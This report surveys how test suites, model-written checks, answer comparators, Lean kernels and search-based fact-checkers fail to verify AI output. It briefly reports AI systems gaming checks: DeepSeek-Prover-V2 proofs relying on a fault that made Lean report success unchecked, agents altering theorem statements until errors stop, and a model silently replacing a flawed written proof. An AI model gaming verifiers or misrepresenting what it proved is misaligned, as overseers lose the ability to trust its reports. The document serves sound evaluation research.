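Later audits have focused on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from real open-source projects. A model receives a problem report and the project's code, and must write a patch without seeing the tests. The patch succeeds if the tests that failed because of the problem now pass and the tests that already passed still do. The project's developers wrote these tests to accompany their own fix, and had no reason to anticipate every wrong fix a model might try.

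*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. GPT-5 first wrote tests aimed at the lines of code that the official fix affects. It then wrote plausible but wrong fixes, and three models voted on whether each was in fact equivalent to the official fix. Whenever a wrong fix passed all the tests so far, GPT-5 wrote another test to reject it. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. These patches came from the 30 highest-ranked coding agents (systems in which a model edits files and runs commands by itself). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

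One task asked for a change in how Django, a toolkit for building websites, gives a database password to another program. The official patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skipped the conversion and still passed, because the only test used the password "secret", which is already text. An added test with a numeric password exposed the difference. That test takes its requirement from the official patch, and a reader who thinks passwords should always be text might call it too strict. Most of the rejections look less debatable. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes.

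Testing for plausible mistakes finds more faulty patches than trying to reach every line. In 190 of the 500 tasks, ordinary model-written tests exposed a faulty patch that had previously passed. Directing tests at uncovered lines raised this to 198, and the second stage, which added tests against plausible wrong fixes, raised it to 251.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Probe to Generate*. They made small harmful edits to the official fixes and ran the original tests on the results. In 77% of the tasks, at least one of the edited fixes passed. In one case, changing Django's `escape()` function, which formats text for web pages, also required changing `urlize()`, which finds links in that text. A patch that changed only `escape()` passed because no test ran `urlize()` on the output of `escape()`.

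These audits give widely different estimates of how many accepted patches are wrong, even for the same benchmark. UTBoost, an earlier project, also used models to write extra tests. The PatchDiff researchers ran every test available in each project and compared behaviour.

| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Patches that had passed | Effect of the added tests |
|---|---|---|
| UTBoost, as Yu and colleagues report it | 11,041 from 30 agents | 105 rejected (1.0%) |
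| SWE-ABS | The same 11,041 | 2,184 rejected (19.8%) |
| PatchDiff, all available developer tests | 877 from three systems | 68 rejected (7.8%) |
| Li and colleagues | Patches from the ten leading agents | Success rates fell by 4.2% to 9.0% |

If every added test were fair, each count of incorrect patches would be a minimum, since even the stronger tests leave some inputs untried. But some added tests are unfair, so the counts may also include correct patches. The audits do show that passing the original tests left a substantial chance that a patch was wrong, and that careful checking often found such errors.

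Harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues applied the same method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where the best agent at the time solved 45.9% of all tasks. Scores fell by an average of 16.5 percentage points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Right programs that fail

SWE-bench Verified exists because the original SWE-bench rejected too many correct patches. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three engineers to a task, and removed those with vague descriptions, unfair tests or results that varied with the computer's setup. This left 500 tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 of these tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced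 engineers reviewed each task, and another team confirmed any problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced details of one particular solution. For a task in Pylint, a tool that examines Python code, the developers' fix added a function named `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the task description never mentions it, so a working patch that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. A task in the mathematics library SymPy described one fault in a function, but its tests came from a change that repaired three.

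The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its model had difficulty solving, and unfair tests are one cause of that difficulty, so the figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 tasks, so if the reviewers were right, at least 16% of the 500 have serious faults. The share among the 362 tasks outside the audit is unknown.

Tests tied to one solution can also give a misleading pass. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered nearly impossible to solve from the description. The tests for one task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes, so the pass was partly evidence of what it had read in training. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

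Some questions have several right answers, and a test that stores only one will reject the others. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, examined 122 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-competition problems with solutions listed as correct. For 35 of the problems, the tests rejected at least one listed solution. Some problems allowed several outputs, but their tests accepted only one. Other tests used inputs that broke the problem's own rules, such as a zero where the input had to be positive, so the correct output was undefined and correct programs could give different results.

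Flaky tests give different results on the same program from one run to the next. Brown and colleagues found them in 11.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original benchmark. Two tasks involved Python sets, which have no fixed order. The official patches sorted the items, but some model-written patches left them unsorted and passed only when the items happened to be in the expected order. These findings are from 2024 and cover one benchmark, so they are better evidence of how the problem arises than of how common it is now.

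Running an unstable test several times still leaves a choice between rejecting some correct patches and accepting some faulty ones. Suppose a correct patch fails for unrelated reasons in 5% of runs. If the verifier requires five passes in five runs, it rejects that patch 23% of the time. If it requires only one pass in five, it almost never rejects the patch, but if a faulty patch has a 50% chance of passing each run, it accepts that patch 97% of the time. It is better to find out why the verdict varies, since the cause may lie in the patch, the test or the machine.

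### Why stricter tests trade one error for another

Wu and colleagues point out that if the patches stay the same and every test must pass, adding a test can only shrink the set of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. The new test therefore cannot increase false acceptances or reduce false rejections. How much each changes depends on whether the test checks the requirement or an incidental detail of the reference solution.

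Added tests can reject correct patches. In SWE-ABS, Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests tied to the official patch, such as tests for the exact wording of an error message. They rewrote or removed those tests before counting the 2,184 rejections. With the 53 tasks left out, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, so the main finding does not depend on the repairs. Yu and colleagues call 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu and colleagues note that this is the share of tasks with a defective test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

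Fixing a test can reduce both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A test that requires an exact error message may reject a correct patch with different wording and accept a wrong patch that prints the message but still processes the bad input. Testing whether the program refuses the bad input would correct both mistakes. Adding more tests can catch more wrong patches but also reject more correct ones, and a clearer specification avoids this trade-off.

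### Tests that models write

A user who asks for new software has no official tests, so coding agents usually write their own. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPATCHTEST*, measured how well such tests tell right patches from wrong ones. They collected 82,579 patches for 619 tasks and labelled each patch right or wrong by whether it passed the official tests. Twelve combinations of model and agent software then wrote tests for the same tasks. The table gives the results for five of these combinations. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that half of the patches are right. It is an upper limit because the tests gave no verdict on some of the wrong patches they failed to reject.

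| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Right patches accepted | Accepted patches that are wrong, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.2% | 40.6% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 25% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches, but they also failed to accept half of the right ones. A patch that passes them is not clearly more trustworthy than one that passes Claude Opus 5's tests, which accepted slightly more wrong patches and many more right ones. Making tests stricter on right and wrong programs alike does little to raise the share of accepted programs that are right.

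A perfect set of tests would fail on the original faulty program, pass on the official fix, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one. The best of the twelve combinations produced such tests for 9.2% of the tasks (57 of 619). Earlier benchmarks required only that the tests fail before the official fix and pass after it, and by that standard the same combination succeeded on 59.3% of the tasks.

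In one task, the web server Caddy failed to start when a setting listed several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the official fix. But they did not check the order of the addresses, which the official tests do, and they required an error when the setting was empty, which the official tests do not. The problem report mentioned neither point. As a result, a patch labelled wrong passed GPT-5.6-sol's tests and one labelled right failed them, and someone who had read only the report could defend both results.

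This also limits what the percentages mean, because the labels come from official tests, and the SWE-bench audits show how those tests can err. Lu and colleagues reduced this risk by excluding tasks whose tests seemed weak or tied to one solution, using a model and then a manual review. The percentages measure agreement with the official tests for the remaining tasks.

Older studies found similar weaknesses when an agent used tests to select its own patches. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues recount, of the 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet that passed model-written tests, 50 failed the hidden official tests, as did 58 of the 176 by GPT-4o. In another experiment, filtering patches with model-written tests kept only a fifth of those that would have passed the official tests, and fewer than half of the patches kept passed them.

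Asking a model to repair weak tests is also risky. Gupta and Joshi cite Rajan's 2026 audit of coding tasks, in which 61.9% of the tests that models wrote for this purpose were defective and rejected the reference patch. This defect is easy to detect by running the new test on the reference patch, but a user with a new request has no such patch.

### Programs written to check an answer

Models also write programs to check answers that are not themselves programs. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and a user asks for the original price. The model answers $48, then checks this with a program that computes 40 × 1.2. The program prints 48, which matches the answer, but the original price was $50, because the discount was 20% of the original price, not the reduced one.

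The program correctly calculated that 40 × 1.2 is 48. The check failed earlier, when the model turned the story into the wrong formula, repeating the mistake it had made in its answer. Running the program again would give the same product. If the model had first answered $50, this program would have rejected that correct answer, and a revision might then have replaced it with a wrong one.

A better program checks the proposed answer by applying the discount to it, just as one checks a solution by substituting it into an equation. Taking 20% off $48 leaves $38.40, not the $40 given in the question, while taking 20% off $50 leaves $40. This check leaves less room for misreading because "take 20% off the original price" is close to the question's wording. A model could still write a check that applies the discount to the wrong amount.

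Running a program exposes calculation errors, such as when a model has the right formula but adds a long column of figures incorrectly. How well checks catch misread questions depends on how often they repeat the misreading. Suppose a model misreads 100 questions out of 1,000. If it repeats the misreading in 80 of its check programs, 80 wrong answers pass. If a different person or model writes the checks and repeats the misreading in only ten cases, ten wrong answers pass. These numbers are invented, but they show why a second program by the same model is weaker evidence than it appears.

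Model-written check programs can be reliable when the task suits them. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), models propose counterexamples to statements in group theory, ring theory and number theory, and a program written by Gemini 3.1 Pro for each statement checks the proposals. The programs had accepted 101 and rejected 76 of the 177 proposals that one of the researchers judged independently. The researcher traced no error to a faulty program. If the 177 were a random sample of similar cases, a standard calculation would put the rate of such errors below about 1.7% with 95% confidence.

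The contrast with the shirt problem may arise because a counterexample is a definite object, such as a particular group, and the statement lists the conditions it must meet. The program only has to test those conditions, so the model that writes it has little to interpret. In a word problem, the model must first work out what the conditions are.

### Comparing an answer with a known one

The third use is to have a program compare a model's answer with a reference answer. A user with a new question has no reference answer, so this check is used mainly to score models on benchmarks and to reward them in training. It is the simplest of the three uses when answers are whole numbers in a fixed format, but it becomes harder when the same answer can be written correctly in many forms.

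*Where the Verifier Fails* measured how often four comparison programs recognise an equivalent answer. It rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that keep their mathematical meaning, for example by adding a space or replacing a fraction with an equal one, so a correct program should accept every rewrite.

| Comparison program | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
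| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line of models | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Exact match, then numerical, then symbolic comparison | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions that it could not read |
| Math-Verify, set to read LaTeX | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

LaTeX is the notation mathematicians use to typeset formulas. The last two rows are the same software with different settings, and they gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the pairs they both judged. Adding a full stop to the end of an expression could turn an acceptance into a rejection. The audit included all kinds of rewrite regardless of how often models produce them, so these percentages are useful for comparing the programs but not for predicting the error rate on a model's actual answers.

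The program in the second row never rejected an equivalent answer. Its failures were crashes and other cases in which it reached no verdict. A system that records a crash as "wrong" turns it into a false rejection, even though the program never compared the two answers.

The same program also accepted some wrong answers. It treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more, including 10,001 for 10,000. That tolerance is sensible for a measured length, but it lets wrong answers through when a question asks for an exact count, such as the number of ways to seat guests at a table. The program accepted 16% of off-by-one answers overall, but the risk for any single answer was either 0% or 100%, depending on the size of the reference answer.

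*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used rule-based checking programs on models' answers to problems from four mathematics collections. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but they recognised only 86% of the right answers on average, and 78% in the hardest collection. On general science questions, the share fell below 60%. Such programs can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", or an angle of 0.5π with 90°. GPT-4o labelled the answers as right or wrong, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on a sample of 1,000.

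Huang and colleagues also found that these programs accepted a smaller share of the correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems that have more complicated answers. A fixed comparison program can therefore understate progress.

A language model can judge equivalence more flexibly than a rule-based program, but it accepts more wrong answers. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, one study that Gupta and Joshi cite found that a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Huang and colleagues got better results by having a model review only the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the share of right answers that were recognised by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of the accepted answers were still right.

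A program that compares a model's answer with a reference answer cannot correct a mistake in the reference. Brown and colleagues gave Llama 3 70B up to 10,000 attempts at each of 128 school mathematics problems, and it reached the listed answer to all but one. They then found that the listed answer to that problem was wrong.

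## Proof checkers and the match between formal statement and claim

Tests cover only the inputs someone tried, while a proof can cover every input. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact meaning. Until recently, people had to translate proofs into such languages by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, as Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines long, so hardly anyone will read it all. Confidence in it depends on the program that checked it and on the exact statement it proves.

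### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A Lean file contains a formal statement, which expresses a claim in Lean's language, and a proof of that statement. People and models usually write the proof as a series of short commands. Lean expands these commands into a complete record of the logical steps, called a proof object, which a small program called the kernel then checks.

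Suppose the statement is "if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold". Lean treats a proof of this as a function that takes a proof of "A and B" and returns a proof of "B and A". The function splits the given proof into a proof of A and a proof of B, then joins them in the opposite order. The kernel confirms that each part proves what it should and that the result is a proof of "B and A". If the function kept the original order, it would return a proof of "A and B", and the kernel would reject it. Long proofs consist of many steps like this one.

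In their MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe Lean's design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel's check does not depend on who wrote a proof or how they found it, so a Lean proof is a certificate that a user can accept from any model.

If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions the statement uses. Many of those definitions come from Mathlib, a shared library with nearly 300,000 theorems. Lean has three standard axioms, but authors can add their own, or write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A single command lists everything a theorem assumes.

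A wrong claim can still get through if the formal statement differs from what its author meant, or if the kernel has a bug.

### Statements that miss the meaning

Fermat's Last Theorem states that *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard presents a faulty translation of it in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean code states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* ≠ *c<sup>n</sup>*. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed.

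Someone trying to prove the statement would discover this mistake, since a false statement has no proof. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built one from Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lean rounds negative results up to 0 when it subtracts natural numbers, so 6 − 20 = 0. The altered version only requires the primes' sum minus the target to be 0 under this rule. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy it for 20 and for every larger even number. Six separate kernels correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. Of 999,998 even targets, the pair had the correct sum only for 6.

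### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard sets out four questions for readers to ask before they accept that a theorem is correct because Lean checked it:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

An expert can usually answer the first question quickly when the statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, which people have checked. Other statements need many new definitions. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite groups. The meaning of its formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. AI wrote the library that contains them, and Buzzard had met nobody who had carefully checked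 its definitions of the rarest groups.

Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence for Axiom's statement being right is that Axiom's system could prove it. If the list had left out a group, the statement would be false and have no proof. But a definition that was accidentally too broad could weaken the theorem and still leave it provable, so someone still has to read the definitions.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows that a paper and its formal code can prove different things. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of 290 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted problems instead of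 papers and found complete Lean proofs for 42% of 372. At that time, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that many of the papers still awaited this check, though he had no reason to expect failures.

Answering the second question can require expensive hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

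To answer the third question, a reader needs to know that the theorem at the end of a huge library is the same as the one in a short file that people have read. Programs such as comparator check this automatically. Answering the fourth question requires checking the proof again with other kernels.

The Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, has passed all four tests. Levent Alpöge released its proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and several kernels had accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all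 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems use only the three standard axioms.

The first question is easy for a famous conjecture, because experts have already vetted the formal statement, but less famous results get less scrutiny. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) audited ten linked projects that aim to multiply large integers faster than the best known method. Five had the status "proved", but two of those had proved only special cases with fixed numbers, not the general claim. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind the website's own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but 13 sentences on the pages claimed more than the files proved.

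### How often translations go wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models misstate a claim by having them translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether each translation that compiled had kept the meaning. An agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search and read Lean's error messages, produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but the judges accepted translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers examined the 67 translations that compiled but were rejected, and a majority agreed with the judges on 54 of them. At least 24% of the agent's translations therefore compiled but had the wrong meaning.

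Lean's error messages contributed to this gap. They accounted for most of the increase in translations that compiled, but the judges rejected nearly half of those additional translations. An agent that edits its code until the errors stop can change what the theorem states.

Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 as judge accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own when it had a single attempt and no tools. It rejected 54 of the newer models' compiling translations, but two other judges classed only four of these as real errors. One of those judges was Claude Opus 5.5, whose own translations were under review, although the researchers had tested the review method against human labels. For textbook statements, the judge's mistakes now seem to be a bigger problem than translation mistakes.

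Model judges differ in the mistakes they make. Mickus and Petkevičius cite LeanTrail, a project that compares papers with their Lean code. Of the results that Gemini 3.8 Flash marked as present in the code, 17.9% were there only in a weaker form. GPT-6 Sol never made this mistake, but it identified only 52.4% of the results that the code did contain. A user relying on GPT-6 Sol in that test would have accepted no weakened statements but would have had to check about half of the faithful ones by hand.

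The problem also affects the formal benchmarks that researchers use to test models. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks and their later versions, about 10,000 problems in total. The checks produced 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases they also produced a machine-checked demonstration of a defect, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem. Some problems appear in several versions, so these counts don't give an error rate.

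Many of the warnings concern Lean's rules for arithmetic, under which 2 − 3 = 0 for natural numbers and 2/0 = 0. Other defects come from careless translation. In one problem the conditions contradicted each other, and since anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof was enough. Another problem asked for an inequality and the cases where its two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out those cases. Such defects can raise a model's score by making problems too easy, or lower it by making them impossible to prove.

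### A proved theorem and an unchecked paper

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, point out that even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written argument. They separate two tasks that people often call autoformalisation. In one, a model receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, it must translate the whole text faithfully, including every lemma and every step of reasoning. Success at the first task doesn't show that the written proof is right.

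Their simplest example is the claim that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that factors this expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The factoring is wrong, since at *x* = 0 the product is −1 while the original expression is 1. The claim is still true, because the correct factors are (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When they asked the model to translate the written proof into Lean, it used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the supposed translation might conclude that the written proof was sound.

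They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The theorem states that a smooth flow under an outside force can break down in finite time, and OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof. Lemma 8.6 of the paper concerns the solution of an equation *N*φ = *F*, where *N* is differentiation in a fixed direction. The paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of φ using *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different method.

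According to Bastounis and colleagues, the problem arises because the model revises its code until Lean accepts a proof, and nothing in that process rewards it for keeping the original reasoning. If the written argument is wrong, the model has to find another one to succeed.

None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that OpenAI's paper contains an error. Mickus and Petkevičius, who cite their work, explain that once the kernel has accepted a complete proof, no strange or trivial lemma inside it can make the final statement false, so a reader has to examine only that statement and its definitions. In the Navier–Stokes case, the weaker lemma was enough to prove the theorem formally.

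The mismatch matters to a mathematician who cites Lemma 8.6 in new work, because that work relies on the bound with *m* + 4 derivatives, which the closest Lean result doesn't establish. The mathematician needs either a separate formal proof of the lemma or a careful review of the paper's argument. So does a student who wants to learn the method from the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, Turing's question of whether a given program ever finishes, because resolving an ambiguity in a text can depend on the answer to a mathematical problem of any difficulty. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works on every text, but people can still compare a particular lemma with a particular piece of code. The researchers did so themselves and found the work slow and delicate. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages,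 it described the same mismatches, taking a little over three minutes for each passage.

### Bugs in the kernel

The other gap appeared in July 2026, when Lean accepted a false proof. The Collatz conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with the help of AI. Both Lean's official kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in a different programming language, accepted it.

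De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's official kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. A specially built definition could therefore make it accept a proof of any statement, including a contradiction. The fault was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements. Kiran Gopinathan reported a short example of the bug on 28 July, and Lean's developers published a fix within an hour.

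Nanoda did not have the same bug, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had an unrelated one that its developer had already fixed. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. The Lean Language Reference's release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), advises anyone who may receive dishonest proofs to update both programs.

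Researchers disagreed about what the episode meant for independent kernels. De Moura argued that they still help, since the false proof had needed two separate bugs. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was unconvinced. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote on 30 July that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Several such cases emerged within weeks. Researchers at OpenAI used AI to search Lean's kernel for more bugs, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) lists some of those they found.

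| Fault in the official kernel | Fixed | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing check on certain definitions (the Collatz case) | 28 July | Yes, but only a version with a bug of its own |
| Several programming mistakes that OpenAI found | By 1 August | No |
| Fault in the way the kernel reused earlier results | 21 August | No |
| Faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | 21 August | Yes |

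A second kernel therefore helps but can accept the same false proof, especially if one kernel copies the other's design. Lean4lean, another independent kernel, had the Collatz bug because its developer had based the affected part on the official code.

All of these false proofs came from people who were looking for bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. However, Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three earlier proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove theorems, that depended on a fault in the software around the kernel. Lean reported success although the kernel had never checked a complete proof. A model can come to rely on such a fault without being told to look for one if its training rewards every proof that Lean reports as successful.

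The software around the kernel can also mislead readers. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed a short, nonsensical proof beside the check marks that Lean displays for correct ones. The problem was not in the kernel, and Lean's developers have fixed it. Readers can reduce the risk by exporting the proof and checking it with separate programs instead of relying on the editor's display.

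Lean's developers responded to the bugs with kernels that come with proofs of their own correctness. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude models wrote under Breitner's supervision. The proof shows that con-leche never accepts a contradiction, as long as ordinary set theory has none. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's code, such as the one behind the Collatz "disproof". It doesn't rule out faults in the compiler that turns that code into a running program, so the developers also produced con-ron, a version in another language that uses a different compiler. The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so relying on con-leche still requires some trust in the older kernel.

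Running several kernels takes little computing time for most projects. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds. De Moura warns that the current method of exporting proofs to other kernels won't scale to the largest new projects, one of which already exceeds 50 million lines. Extra kernels also don't catch misstated theorems, as Karazoupis's version of Goldbach's conjecture shows.

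### Proofs about software

The same method can check programs. The formal statement is then the specification, and a proof shows that the program meets it for every input the specification allows. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote formal specifications and proofs for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark whose tests let many wrong patches through.

One task concerns Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, which sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot from a simplified set of points. The formal specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a program that always drew an enormous box would satisfy the specification.

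The repaired code calls functions that the patch leaves unchanged. Proving facts about all of them would take too much work, so an AI agent instead describes each one with an axiom, an assumption about what the function returns. In the Matplotlib task, one axiom is that a certain function returns all the points in order when it is set to keep them all. Verifiers cannot read ordinary Python, so the agent rewrites the repaired code in a form they can read, such as Lean. The rewritten code must have a proof that it meets the specification, given the axioms. The original faulty code, rewritten in the same way, must fail to verify.

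Ma and colleagues identify three places where no proof can connect the formal material to what it represents. They rely there on tests and on models that look for counterexamples:

| Formal material | What it has to match | How the researchers check the match |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the people who wanted the change meant | Models look for wrong programs that satisfy it and right programs that don't |
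| Axioms | The unchanged Python functions | The real functions run on random inputs and on inputs that models choose |
| Verified program | The Python patch | Both versions run on at least 100,000 generated inputs, and a model compares them step by step |

The proof covers every input, but a user who runs the Python patch also depends on these three matches. The researchers consider the least reliable part to be the Python copy of the verified program, which a model writes so that they can run it against the real code.

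The researchers used the benchmark to test Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its patches that passed every official test still failed on other inputs the researchers found. Giving the model a more structured specification in ordinary English did not solve this. Giving it the correct formal specification raised the share of tasks it resolved from 85.0% to 95.1%.

Some of that gain may come from information in the specifications rather than from proof. The agents that wrote the correct specifications had seen the official patch and tests, and had adjusted each specification so that any program that satisfied it would also pass the tests. The specifications could therefore settle questions that the problem report had left open, although the researchers did screen them for clues to the patch.

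A user with a new request has no such specification. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to write its own specification and verify its code against it, it resolved no more tasks than it did without one. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed the researchers' audit. Ma and colleagues also report that 92% of the specifications from unresolved tasks failed the audit, compared with 51% from resolved tasks. These figures can't all describe the same set of specifications, because if at least 51% failed in each group, at most 49% could have passed overall. The comparison still links faulty specifications with failed tasks, but about half of the resolved tasks had faulty specifications too. The most common fault was covering only part of the required behaviour, as when a specification requires a box around every point but sets no limit on its size.

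## Search results as evidence

Most questions people ask a language model are about the world and usually can't be checked by running a program or proving a theorem, so the usual tool is a search engine. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026 whether Alex Chriss was the CEO of PayPal. The model searched once, received 18 results, opened none of them and answered yes, citing an article on PayPal's website. The article was out of date because Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

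The search established that an article on PayPal's site named Chriss as CEO. A search result shows only that a page contains a statement. To conclude that the statement is true, a user must also assume that pages of this kind are usually right about such matters and still current.

### From an answer to a verdict

An automated fact-checker splits the answer into claims, writes a query for each one, retrieves results, chooses which pages to use, reads them and gives a verdict.

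Splitting an answer into separate claims usually works. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 claims that a model had split out of longer answers. One claim misstated the original, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. But a bad split can produce a wrong verdict even when the verifier judges every part correctly, as *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out. For example, if an answer claims that only Alice and Bob signed a letter, splitting it into "Alice signed" and "Bob signed" loses the word "only", so the answer passes even if Carol signed too. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that when a claim with several parts is left whole, verifiers tend to accept all of it on evidence for one part.

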